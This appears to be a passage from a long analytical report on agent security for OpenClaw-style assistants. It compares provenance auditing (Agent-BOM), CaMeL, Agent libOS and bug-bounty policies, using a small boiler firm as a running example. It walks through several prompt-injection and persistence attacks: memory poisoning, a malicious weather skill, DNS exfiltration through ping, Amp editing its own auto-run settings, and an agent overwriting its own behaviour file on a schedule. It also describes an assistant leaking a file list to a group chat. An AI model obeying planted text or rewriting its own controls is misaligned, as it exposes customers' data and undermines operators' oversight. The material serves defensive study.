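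Taken literally, the rule's second condition also leaves undecided how to judge a planted note that the agent has saved but not yet used. In October, the boiler firm would like to find such notes before the assistant acts on them. It could look for saved notes from untrusted sources, but it would need a different rule to decide which to remove.

### The other three cases

In the second case, Li and colleagues installed a skill described as answering weather questions. Its code also read sensitive local files, sent their contents to an outside address and deleted local resources. The researchers altered the agent's memory so that the skill would run at the start of every session. The audit compared the skill's stated purpose with its code, then traced a weather request to the tool that executed it. It found a supply-chain vulnerability and unexpected code execution.

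The static layer is essential here because choosing a weather skill for a weather request looks correct, and the auditor finds the problem only by examining the skill's contents. The scenario also shows why Li and colleagues had to place telemetry beyond the attacker's reach, since code that deletes local files might otherwise delete the evidence. The researchers installed the skill themselves, so the scenario doesn't show how an attacker would persuade someone to install it.

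The third case has a planner agent and two executor agents. The attacker changes the goal in a message to one executor, which then takes on the wrong role and passes the altered task to the other. The auditor compares the planner's original goal with the message that arrived and finds that they differ. The message's authentication is also marked invalid in the records. The auditor then traces the message forward and reaches verdicts of goal hijacking, insecure communication between agents and cascading failure.

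Comparing the message as sent with the message as received works because someone altered it in transit. Suppose instead that text on a supplier's page misleads the boiler firm's parts agent, which then sends the assistant a false message. That message would arrive unaltered and with valid authentication, so the auditor would have to continue tracing back through the parts agent's own context to the supplier's page.

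The final case starts with a malicious agent whose system prompt falsely claims authority and tells it to send emails without confirmation. It passes this instruction to another agent, which saves it as a user preference. When a user later asks the second agent to send an email, it does so without confirmation. The verdicts are rogue agent, exploitation of trust between people and agents, and abuse of identity and privilege. The user's request was legitimate, so the finding depends on a record that sending email required confirmation.

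### How much the evaluation shows

Li and colleagues ran the scenarios in OpenClaw version 2026.2.6 with GPT-5 as the model, reproducing attacks described in earlier papers. The four scenarios cover all ten OWASP categories, but each category appears in only one scenario. The results are reasonable evidence that the graph can represent many kinds of attack, but they provide little evidence of how reliably an auditor would find a previously unidentified attack.

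The paper reports no benign runs, no error rates and no trial by auditors outside the team. The researchers designed the rules and built the scenarios, so they knew where each attack began and what it did. They describe the reconstructions as accurate, but four known examples can't establish how often the method would miss an attack or accuse an innocent sender.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why the missing benign runs matter. The study checked recorded agent runs against five general rules written in formal logic, such as one requiring approval before a destructive action. In AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt-injection tests, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%).

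At those rates, if one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, the proportion of flagged runs that were attacks would be

(0.01 × 0.701) ÷ (0.01 × 0.701 + 0.99 × 0.293) ≈ 0.024.

An auditor would have to examine about 42 flagged runs for each successful attack found. The problem was worst in the banking tests, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs. AgentDojo's records contained no approvals, so the rules mostly identified risky types of action, such as payments, which also occur in benign runs.

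We can't infer Agent-BOM's error rate from these figures. Its rules use the source of the material as well as the type of action, and Kekatos and colleagues found that rules with access to such information were better at distinguishing attacks from normal work. But the banking result shows that a method can look impressive when its test contains only attacks.

#### Who decides what is abnormal?

An Agent-BOM audit begins by finding a node with "abnormal semantics" or dangerous behaviour. Li and colleagues don't specify who or what judges this, which matters because an administrator might save a genuine maintenance rule that looks much like the attacker's.

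*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested this problem with an agent that could skip a safety step if its memory showed that the step had already run. The benign tests used genuine entries in several styles, including one worded like a forgery. A filter called SENTINEL, which judged entries by their wording, rejected the genuine entries in that style and lost 33% of legitimate operation. The study's defence compared each claim with a ledger of actual events and rejected none of the genuine entries. This supports Agent-BOM's use of origins and recorded events, and suggests that searching for suspicious wording is a poor way to choose where the audit starts.

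A human reviewer could judge the meaning of a few runs, but probably not every email the boiler firm receives. A language model could read more of them, but the attacker's text might include instructions addressed to that model. The auditor would then have to assume that the model resists planted instructions, which is a stronger assumption than that its weights are intact.

#### What counts as a source?

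A related difficulty with the backward trace is that the harness's records do not show which sentence caused the model's decision. If an auditor treats everything in the context as an influence, nearly every action by the boiler firm's assistant will trace back to an untrusted source, because its job is to answer outsiders' emails. Linking an action only to text that matches it avoids this problem but misses paraphrases. The model's written reasoning may help, but the model wrote it after reading the same hostile text, which may have influenced it.

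*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates what influenced a decision from what supported it. A false memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. An auditor therefore needs to establish both that the note affected the assistant and that nothing legitimate justified what the assistant did. The second may be easier to show for Mrs Adeyemi's address, since no reasonable quotation for a stranger requires another customer's details.

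Accurate records can also contain false text written by an attacker. Kekatos and colleagues tested a simple check on where data had come from and found that one planted line defeated it in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attacker didn't need to alter the log, because the check relied on text that the attacker could write. The researchers stopped the evasion by tying each piece of data to the lookup that produced it, which neither reduced detection nor increased alarms on benign runs. Agent-BOM's source attribute should therefore come from the harness's record of how a value arrived. For example, if an email claims to quote the firm's own calendar, the source should be recorded as the email.

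The software that turns raw events into graph nodes also belongs on the list of trusted components. In an early version of the test by Kekatos and colleagues, this software mistook the letters "ack" in Slack tool names for an approval and classified some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Fixing these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered alarms on benign activity from 31.7% to 29.3%. Agent-BOM has to identify goals, reasoning and decisions, which leaves more room for interpretation than recognising a payment. Its trusted base includes the faithful collection of evidence, but doesn't explicitly include the correct translation of that evidence into graph nodes.

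#### The comparison with other methods

Li and colleagues also compare Agent-BOM with nine families of methods, including inventories, logs and other kinds of provenance (records of how something came about). Only Agent-BOM gets full marks on all six questions. The closest competitor, which records an agent's reasoning, gets full marks on two. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves and used the same six questions to design Agent-BOM, so the comparison is a useful account of the gaps they set out to fill but not an independent evaluation.

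An independent comparison would have been hard to arrange, because Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain of provenance. Even without a new benchmark, Li and colleagues could have run their rules on ordinary OpenClaw tasks and counted the false alarms.

The paper responds to complaints about incomplete detection by saying that the graph supports an audit but does not guarantee that it will find everything. It acknowledges that missing instrumentation, coarse memory records or incorrect attributes can produce partial paths and ambiguous verdicts. This limit on the claim is fair, and it means a missed attack wouldn't by itself refute the method. However, an auditor deciding whether to use the method still needs to know how often it misses attacks.

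### Vulnerable models and backdoored models

The scope statement and the rules are less consistent when the model itself is the weak component. The rule for supply-chain vulnerabilities covers "vulnerable models", but the definition of the trusted base excludes attackers who can modify the weights or deploy a backdoored model.

The two positions are partly compatible. A model with exactly the weights its provider released may still be vulnerable because it readily follows planted instructions. The boiler firm may also have connected its assistant to an unapproved model by mistake. Agent-BOM has a node for the model and an edge connecting it to the agent, so an auditor could check the model's name, version and source without examining the weights.

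But Li and colleagues give tools, skills and prompts as examples of where this rule starts and leave out the model node. Their conditions also fit a model poorly, because the first requires the auditor to find malicious or untrusted behaviour in the component itself. In the weather case, the auditor could read the skill's code, but reading a model's weights would not reveal a hidden trigger in the same way.

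If such a trigger existed, the audit could identify the wrong cause. Suppose someone had trained the boiler firm's model to disclose a customer record whenever an email contained a particular phrase. The graph would show an outsider's email entering the context, followed by the leak. An auditor who assumed the weights were intact might conclude that the email contained a planted instruction and blame its sender, who could have used the phrase by chance. The assumption about weights therefore affects how the auditor explains an attack, as well as which attacks the audit covers.

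The most consistent reading is that the model's identity and its susceptibility to planted text are in scope, while hidden behaviour in its weights is not. The paper does not make this distinction explicitly.

### Adding the agent's kernel to the trusted base

Deng and colleagues study the same agent software, OpenClaw, but trust a different set of components, including the agent's kernel. This kernel is OpenClaw's core program, *pi-coding-agent*, not the kernel of the operating system. It manages memory, plans tasks and coordinates their execution, while plugins supply additional tools.

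| Component | Li and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Trusted | Trusted |
| Operating system | Kernel trusted | Trusted |
| Cryptographic primitives | Trusted | Trusted |
| Hardware | Not listed | Trusted |
| Agent's kernel | Not listed; the graph has a node for agent code | Trusted |
| Sandbox | Trusted | Not listed; attempts to escape are in scope |
| Telemetry | Trusted | Not listed |

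The papers treat telemetry differently because they have different aims. Li and colleagues reconstruct past events, so false records would undermine their conclusions. Deng and colleagues analyse threats and possible defences, so they do not need to prove what happened in a particular run.

Trust in the agent's kernel is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues call the kernel a minimal trusted computing base, but it handles memory, planning and execution, which is a lot for a minimal base. They also criticise OpenClaw for loading plugins without strict integrity checks. If the kernel loads the plugins, the missing check is a weakness in a trusted component, and an auditor who excluded the kernel would miss it.

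One solution is to assume that nobody has altered the kernel's code but still audit whether it makes the right checks. Li and colleagues' approach better allows for such an audit because their graph includes the agent's code and its dependencies. However, they collect some of their evidence by instrumenting OpenClaw itself, so the audit depends on at least those parts of the software working correctly.

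The papers disagree most directly about the sandbox. Li and colleagues assume that code cannot escape it. Deng and colleagues cite Snyk Labs research on bypassing OpenClaw's sandbox, and warn that incorrect settings can let a restricted session reach tools on the host machine. OpenClaw also lets users turn sandboxing off. This does not invalidate the four Agent-BOM cases, which do not involve a sandbox escape. But a firm relying on the same assumptions has to confirm that its sandbox is on, correctly configured and strong enough for the code it runs. If a malicious skill escaped and changed the audit records, the resulting graph might show only an ordinary weather request.

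## Treating the model as untrusted

With Li and colleagues' method, the boiler firm can find out in October how Mrs Adeyemi's address reached a stranger, but it would have preferred software that blocked the disclosure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, since revised) aims for that kind of prevention. The security claim has to hold whatever the model does, even if the model follows every planted instruction it reads.

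The researchers compare the model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system confines the program and decides which files it may open, rather than relying on the program's good behaviour. In an agent, the trusted base consists of the host system, the isolation around the agent, the policy, the reference monitor and any labels the system puts on its data.

The model is also a possible attacker of that base. Anyone who can plant text may be able to choose what the model writes, so designers have to treat each of its requests as if the attacker had sent it. Some requests will target the monitor instead of the customer records. Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the paper, demonstrated this on Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file. A planted instruction made Amp add commands to the list of those that ran automatically, or add an attacker's server to its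 configuration. Either change let unauthorised code run on the developer's machine. The boiler firm therefore can't keep its list of approved recipients in a file or note that the assistant can edit.

The paper's scope excludes hallucination, sycophancy and deception by the model because these involve no outside attacker. The monitor blocks a prohibited action whatever its cause, so it doesn't need to determine whether an attacker was involved.

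### One request through the monitor

Suppose the model has read the stranger's hidden line and tries to send him Mrs Adeyemi's address.

1. Request: the model writes a call to the email tool. The harness turns it into a structured request and adds facts that the model can't supply, such as who sent the email that started the session.
2. Policy lookup: the monitor finds the rule for outgoing email, which allows a customer's details to go only to that customer.
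3. Decision: the monitor compares the recipient with the customer whose details are in the message. They differ, so it refuses. Any reason the model gave for the request has no effect.
4. Response: the harness tells the model that the call failed. If the monitor had allowed the call, it would also have had to check what came back.

The response must be checked because a valid request can return more data than the task requires. The assistant may look up Mrs Adeyemi's record to find her appointment, but the record might also contain her key safe code. The trusted software should remove that code before the model sees the record.

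Step 3 depends on the monitor being able to identify whose details the message contains. Searching for her address would catch an exact copy, but a model can disguise what it sends. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a planted prompt made the assistant encode private data inside a harmless-looking link. A system can track where the message's contents came from instead of relying on their wording.

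### How labels spread

Information-flow control can start with two labels, *open* and *private*. The boiler firm's price list is open, and anything taken from a customer's record is private. The monitor blocks private text from going to outsiders.

This works well in ordinary software, where the system can see which values a program used to calculate a result. A language model mixes everything in its context, so the safe assumption is that every input influenced the output, which therefore takes the strictest label in the context:

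L(output) = max(L(x₁), L(x₂), …, L(xₙ)), where open < private.

Suppose someone asks the firm what a boiler service costs. The harness loads the price list and twenty saved notes, one of which mentions Mrs Adeyemi's key safe. The assistant answers with only the price, but the monitor blocks the answer because it is labelled private. The assistant also saves a note about the enquiry. That note is labelled private too, so it will restrict any later session that loads it.

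If one note in ten were private and the harness picked twenty at random, the chance of loading at least one private note would be about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The chance rises as more notes inherit the label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Once every item has the strictest label, the monitor can no longer use the labels to tell a price from a key-safe code.

Trustworthiness labels cause the same problem. An output takes the label of its least trustworthy input, and each of the assistant's sessions begins with an outsider's email. A rule that untrusted text must never lead to a booking would therefore stop the assistant from doing its job.

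The researchers suggest measuring how much each input affected the output, for instance by removing one and seeing whether the action changes. If the assistant quotes the same price without the key-safe note, the note probably had no influence. A person or program could also downgrade a label by declaring private data safe to release (declassification) or by accepting untrusted data as trusted (endorsement). The paper says correct downgrading has been an open problem for nearly two decades. Even deciding what to label is difficult, because a stream of tokens has no natural divisions like files or variables. One practical option is to label the system, user and tool parts of the context separately.

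### Eleven attacks by violated principle

To support their position, the researchers analysed eleven attacks on real agents and identified which security principles each one violated. The totals in their summary table differ slightly from those in their case descriptions.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks in the summary table | Attacks in the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data moves only where the policy allows | 11 | 11 |
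| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker cannot alter the trusted base | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by people | 2 | 1 |

The two versions differ, for example, on the ChatGPT app that leaked conversations after a website planted instructions in its memory. Both list tamper resistance, because outside text changed a store that the app treated as the user's preferences, and secure information flow, because the user's conversations reached the attacker's server. The description also lists least privilege, because the app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request required it. The description is more convincing because the attack depended on that access.

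The description of an attack on Cursor, a code editor, lists two principles that the table omits, complete mediation and tamper resistance. For an attack on ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent, the table lists the human weak link but the description does not. These classifications involve judgement. Neither the table nor the description lists the human weak link for the Cursor attack, even though that attack required a developer to have turned off confirmation prompts.

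In another case, a prompt hidden in a code file told Claude Code, a programming agent, to read secrets such as access keys and include them in a host name for the `ping` command. To find that host, the computer sent a query through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, and the query delivered the secrets to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but `ping` was on its list of commands that needed none.

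The check in Claude Code applied its list correctly, but the list was wrong. The developers wanted to stop data from leaving, while the check worked with command names. The paper calls this mismatch between a policy and the level at which software enforces it a semantic gap. The gap is harder to close in agents because one agent may use shells, websites and programming interfaces, each with its own ways of sending data.

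Secure information flow appears in all eleven cases partly because the researchers interpret it broadly. They define it in terms of sensitive data leaking to untrusted places, but in one attack on Devin, a coding agent, they also count accepting instructions from an unknown source as a violation. By that standard, almost any successful prompt injection violates the principle. The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from Rehberger's published work, so the counts shouldn't be read as estimates of how common each weakness is. The analysis gives plausible reasons why better system design could have stopped these attacks, but the researchers did not build the defences and rerun the attacks against them.

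### Who writes the policy?

An app developer can choose from a fixed list of permissions because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent receives new tasks in ordinary language and may change its plan as it learns more, so its permissions have to change too.

Suppose the boiler firm's instruction is "don't share sensitive customer details", and a landlord asks when the engineer will visit his tenant. The instruction doesn't settle whether an appointment time is sensitive, but the monitor needs a definite rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a formal policy is correct if it and the original instruction agree on whether to allow each action in every situation the system can reach. The researchers identify three obstacles:

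- Grounding: someone has to define words such as "sensitive" and "trusted" in terms of the agent's actual data and tools.
- Checking: ordinary language is ambiguous, so an automatic test of whether the policy matches the instruction can itself be wrong.
- Synthesis: the method that writes the policy needs a measurable limit on how far the result may depart from the instruction, and it has to revise the policy as the task changes.

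They present all three as open research problems. Existing methods usually use a language model to translate the instruction and don't validate the result. The security claim depends heavily on the policy, so leaving these problems open is a large concession.

The researchers object to having a second model judge each action. This may seem simpler because the model can read the instruction directly, but they argue that such a monitor is unpredictable and open to the same kinds of attack, and that no precise specification exists against which to prove it correct. Adding more models may help less than it appears to, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

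One advantage of having a model write the policy in advance, rather than judge actions as they happen, is that the firm can read and test the rules before any hostile email arrives. Even so, *CapLite* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It compares its own defence with DRIFT, IPIGuard and Progent, which rely on model-written security artefacts such as rules. Those three let through 214, 435 and 676 attacks respectively, while CapLite let through none. But they also completed more tasks under attack (35–41% against about 29%) and differ from CapLite in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the rules.

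### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, reduces the label problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it extends his earlier proposal for two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted material but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

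At the boiler firm, the standing instructions would have to serve as the user's request. For a request to move a visit, the privileged model might write this plan:

1. Get the email, and take the sender's address from the mail system.
2. Look up the customer with that address.
3. Ask the quarantined model which date the email requests, and accept only a date.
4. Book that date and send a confirmation to the sender.

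The plan exists before either model reads the email. If the email contains a hidden request for Mrs Adeyemi's details, only the quarantined model sees it, and that model can return only a date.

Separating the models isn't enough by itself. Suppose step 2 instead asked the quarantined model for the customer's name. The stranger could make it return "Adeyemi", and the plan would look up Mrs Adeyemi's record without any change to its steps. CaMeL therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A policy written in Python checks the tags before each tool call. If Mrs Adeyemi's record is tagged as readable only by her and the firm, the policy can block the plan from sending it to the stranger.

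CaMeL trusts the user's request, the system prompt, the outputs of some tools, the interpreter and the policies, so a malicious request from a user falls outside its threat model. Willison quotes its developers as acknowledging that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved". Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and people who receive too many approval requests may start accepting them without thinking.

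Dehghantanha adds that several individually permitted flows may combine into a leak, and that side channels, which reveal information through a program's behaviour instead of its messages, remain possible. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a program that uses a secret number to decide how many times to contact a website, so anyone who can read the website's log can learn the number. They also point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final text, so an instruction planted in a document could end up in a summary and mislead the person reading it.

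False data can do harm even when the plan stays fixed. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant misleading data instead of instructions. CaMeL's two-model design, without its data-flow policies, reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 25.0%. Some attacks still worked because they imitated the markers between pieces of data, which caused the quarantined model to extract the wrong value. Adding the normal policies lowered the rate only slightly more, to 23.1%. A strict mode stopped every attack by also tracking implicit flows, in which untrusted data affects a result indirectly, for instance by determining which branch of a program runs.

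CaMeL's policies also examine one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement about a whole task, such as resolving every open ticket before finishing. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by modeling the plan's possible states and checking them against the rules before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, and the privileged model can revise the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

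### What the restrictions cost

People who favour making the model itself robust argue that system-level security requires major redesign and makes agents slower and less useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that there is a trade-off, but argues that perfect robustness is hard even to define, because the model would have to judge what a user meant and whether an instruction was harmful. It also argues that a model is unsuitable as the only safeguard against deleted or stolen data, because a small change in input can greatly alter the model's behaviour.

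The point about intent also applies to policies. Whoever writes the rule about landlords has to resolve the same ambiguity a model would face, but an auditor can at least inspect how a written rule resolves it.

Defences that treat the model as untrusted made agents substantially less useful in tests. In *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL gave the best protection overall but caused the largest drop in ordinary task performance on four of five models. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) found that system-level defences withstood adaptive attacks better than the other existing defences it tested, but blocked much legitimate work on AgentDyn, a harder set of tests.

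Some of the loss occurs because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore added descriptions of output formats to the tools, which a developer needs to do only once for a given set of tools. Other losses are harder to remove. If a customer writes "please follow the access instructions in the attachment", an assistant with a fixed plan can't simply read the instructions and decide what to do next.

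Running costs vary widely between designs. *CapLite* reports that CaMeL stopped all but 20 of 13,935 attacks, and that CapLite was equally useful at less than a fifth of the cost. On 17 desktop tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL cost $5.40 in model fees, while Fides, another design that tracks information flow, cost $76.07.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest matching the restrictions to the risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment might need a quick confirmation, and irreversible or external actions would need the full checks and approval. This would help an assistant that mostly organises files, but it would help the boiler firm much less because nearly every task its assistant handles ends with an email to someone outside the firm.

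### Agent libOS and the changing plan

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) takes a different approach and allows untrusted text to change the agent's plan. It is designed for agents that keep running, install skills and write their own tools. A new skill or tool may let the agent request new actions, but it doesn't give the agent permission to perform them. If the boiler firm's assistant installed a skill for exporting customer lists, the model could request an export, but the runtime would block it unless the assistant already had authority over that data.

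Before an operation runs, all of these conditions must hold:

- the process making the request is active;
- it has permission for that operation on that resource;
- the operation is within any limits set for the current task;
- a fixed policy or a person approves it;
- enough of the resource budget remains;
- the request goes through a controlled operation that performs these checks.

No condition can compensate for another. A person's approval, for example, can't replace a missing permission.

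A separate check covers information leaving the system. Combined data takes the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust level of its sources, even if the model doesn't appear to have used them all. The host software keeps a register of the most sensitive data each destination may receive. For some destinations, a person can approve a single release of particular data to a particular recipient, without changing the data's labels.

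This approach limits label explosion but doesn't eliminate it. By default, an unregistered destination can't receive anything above normal sensitivity, so the firm's reply about the price of a service could still fail because a private note was in the context.

Agent libOS trusts its own runtime, the host operating system, the Python interpreter, the storage system, approved extensions and the person who grants approvals. It trusts outside services only as far as their declared role requires. It doesn't trust the model's output, skills or code that the agent writes. Zhang doesn't claim that the system prevents prompt injection, undoes irreversible actions or controls what a trusted recipient does with data. An attacker could still persuade the boiler firm's assistant to cancel visits if the task allowed cancellations. Agent libOS also isn't a strong sandbox, since an approved program can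 act with the host account's authority outside the runtime's checks.

Zhang recorded 119 effects across 33 scripted tasks. None was unauthorised, and the system refused no permitted action. A simple wrapper around the tools allowed 20 unauthorised effects in the same tasks. Because the scripts fixed the agent's actions, the tasks test the checks, not how a model behaves under attack. The system also produced no unauthorised effects with one of its approval checks removed, so the tasks don't show that this check improves safety. In a separate test with a real model, all 12 runs met the safety and usefulness criteria. Some of those runs included planted instructions, but the test covered only one model and four kinds of workflow. Zhang reports no AgentDojo results, so the system's protection and drawbacks can't be compared directly with CaMeL's.

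## Requiring a broken boundary before calling it a vulnerability

CaMeL and Agent libOS assume that a model will sometimes follow planted instructions. On that assumption, a report showing only that a model followed one adds nothing new, so the people who receive security reports about agents have to decide what else a report must show. OpenClaw's maintainers want evidence that the attacker got past a protection, such as a login or a sandbox. OpenAI and Google, which pay outside researchers for reports through bug bounty programmes, mostly want evidence of harm.

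### One boundary around each gateway

OpenClaw runs through a gateway, a program that authenticates callers, manages sessions, stores the configuration and sends commands to paired devices. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* draws one trust boundary around each gateway. Each boundary contains a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. The maintainers trust anyone who has logged in as an operator or can edit the gateway's configuration files.

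If the boiler firm's assistant runs on OpenClaw, any agent on the gateway that runs outside a sandbox can, by default, read every other agent's sessions and send messages to them. A session identifier only selects a conversation and doesn't prove that the caller may read it. The firm can give each colleague a role with limited powers, but the maintainers describe these roles as guardrails for people who work together, not as isolation between users. The firm can restrict the apprentice's agent from seeing what the office manager's agent has been doing through the gateway's settings, but users who might attack one another need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or operating system accounts.

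The maintainers use the same boundary to decide which reports to act on. They close "prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass". A policy could be a list of permitted tools, and "auth" is authentication, the check on who is calling. OpenClaw also trusts installed plugins, so the maintainers expect that a plugin may read files or run commands. A valid report about a plugin would have to show, for example, that the gateway loaded it without authentication. Reports of attacks that require write access to trusted local files, including the memory file, are also out of scope.

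A copy of the reporting policy from OpenClaw (2026) excludes "Prompt injection attacks" with no qualification. The qualified wording is more useful because researchers can see from it what would make a report valid. Under that wording, the maintainers can also accept a report of an attack that starts with a planted instruction.

The report of the ClawJacked flaw met the test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking*, OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections from its own machine on the assumption that local access was safe, but a web page open in the user's browser could also make such a connection. A script on the page could guess the gateway's password hundreds of times a second, because the limit on guesses didn't apply to local connections. It could then register as a trusted device without the user seeing a prompt, and take full control of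 the agent. The article calls this indirect prompt injection, although none of the steps requires the model to read anything. Oasis Security, which revealed the high-severity flaw, praised OpenClaw's volunteers for fixing it quickly.

### Why the maintainers want a bypass

OpenClaw's maintainers tell operators to decide first who can talk to the assistant, then where it can act, and to consider the model last. Operators should assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and should limit the damage that could follow. The maintainers say most failures happen when someone messages the bot and it does what they ask, without any exotic exploit.

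If attackers can always find another wording that works, a report of one such wording gives the maintainers little to fix. The maintainers don't train the model, and each operator chooses which one to use, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The ClawJacked report, by contrast, described a missing limit on password guesses, and the maintainers could add that limit for every user.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a related distinction between a vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs fixing, and an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature. In the second case, Google would usually keep the feature and add protections against misuse at scale. The boiler firm's assistant has an abuse risk in this sense because it can't answer strangers' emails without reading them.

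A strict rule also saves time, because a maintainer can decide fairly quickly whether a report identifies a bypass, but has to do much more work to decide how seriously a persuasive email might harm somebody. IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* quotes Turso, a database company that closed its bounty programme in May 2026, as saying that a poor report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read. Even before this became a common complaint, most reports led to no change. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counts more than 140 reports about generative AI products, of which about one in six led to a mitigation, a rate similar to that of Google's other programmes.

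### Harm without a bypass

The main objection is that an attacker can do serious damage using only what the agent has permission to do. Researchers at Zenity Labs, whose work The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* describes, showed this with an OpenClaw agent connected to an employee's Slack and Google Workspace accounts:

1. The agent reads a document containing a hidden prompt.
2. The prompt makes it add a new chat integration, a Telegram bot whose access key belongs to the attacker.
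3. The attacker sends the agent commands through Telegram and no longer needs the document.
4. The agent sets up a task that overwrites SOUL.md, the file that defines its behaviour, every two minutes. The attacker keeps control even if someone removes the Telegram bot.
5. The attacker installs a program for controlling the computer remotely.

If the agent had permission to add integrations, schedule tasks and edit its own files, no login or sandbox failed. Read literally, OpenClaw's rule would mean closing a report of this attack. The exclusion for reports that need write access to local files might also apply, although here the attacker gained that access through the agent instead of starting with it. Much the same applies to memory poisoning, because in the routes that Dash and colleagues identified, the attacker gets the agent to write the false note.

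Zenity's researchers blame the architecture, in which the agent reads outside documents in the same context as its user's instructions and relies mainly on the model's own defences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would count an agent's ability to rewrite its own settings as a failure of tamper resistance. OpenClaw's maintainers could answer that no boundary existed at that point. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the disagreement is over whether the product should have had a boundary there.

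Under this rule, a system with fewer protections has fewer reportable vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's default for a single trusted operator lets the agent run commands on the host machine without asking for approval, and the maintainers say this is intentional. If a planted email makes such an agent delete a folder, the attack hasn't bypassed any protection. If the operator had turned on a sandbox and the same command had escaped from it, the report would be valid. A short list of confirmed vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure unless the auditor has also checked which protections are on.

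### The operator's share of the work

The maintainers reply that they intend access limits and isolation to protect users, and that the operator has to set these up. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) describes the software as a personal assistant for one trusted operator and warns against using it as a barrier between hostile users.

Limiting who can contact the assistant would help the boiler firm little, because new customers are strangers. The firm would gain more by restricting what the assistant can access. It could replace the assistant's access to the whole customer database with a lookup that returns only the sender's appointment, and run the email agent in a sandbox on its own gateway. The stranger's hidden line might still influence the model, but the assistant couldn't retrieve Mrs Adeyemi's address.

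This is good advice, but many operators don't follow it. The Decoder reports a scan that found 954 OpenClaw installations with open gateway ports, many without authentication. Harm can also occur without an attacker. *Your assistant, your machine, your risk* (Padmanabhan, 2026) retells an early case from the project's documentation in which a user asked the assistant to list the files in a home directory, and it posted the whole list in a group chat.

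The choice of model also affects how much harm gets through. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 6,000 emails failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions against following commands in emails, and Irarrázaval suspects that a less capable model would have done worse. He had also told it not to reply, so an attacker had to overcome that instruction first. In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a journalist used a locally hosted Qwen3 model to summarise unread emails every five minutes, and compromised the test computer by email. These informal tests had different setups, so they don't measure how much the model contributed.

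Irarrázaval's assistant kept its secret, but the emails cost him more than $500 in model fees, and Google suspended the assistant's mailbox, which took three days to restore. A small firm would notice both problems, even though neither required a bypass.

The objection is strongest when it concerns OpenClaw's defaults. The maintainers argue that a report should identify something they can fix, and they can change a default much more easily than they can make every model resist planted text. Running commands without approval may suit someone who gives the assistant instructions all day, but it is a poor default for an assistant that reads strangers' emails. A firm that accepts it might not realise that it has made a security decision.

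### Bounties that require harm

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks of abuse and harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", so researchers don't have to show a broken boundary. One category covers text from an attacker that reliably takes over a victim's agent and makes it perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". This makes reports easier to confirm, but it excludes less reliable attacks that can still succeed if the attacker sends many emails.

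Two other categories cover OpenAI agents that perform disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and agents that perform some other potentially harmful action. Reports in the second category must indicate "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks, in which someone gets a model to ignore its safety training, are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that anyone could easily find with a search engine.

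OpenAI may reward a report outside its categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the researcher identifies "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Whether a flaw can be fixed is also central to the case for OpenClaw's rule. The researcher must also demonstrate the problem safely. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*, any account used as a victim must be a test account that the researcher owns.

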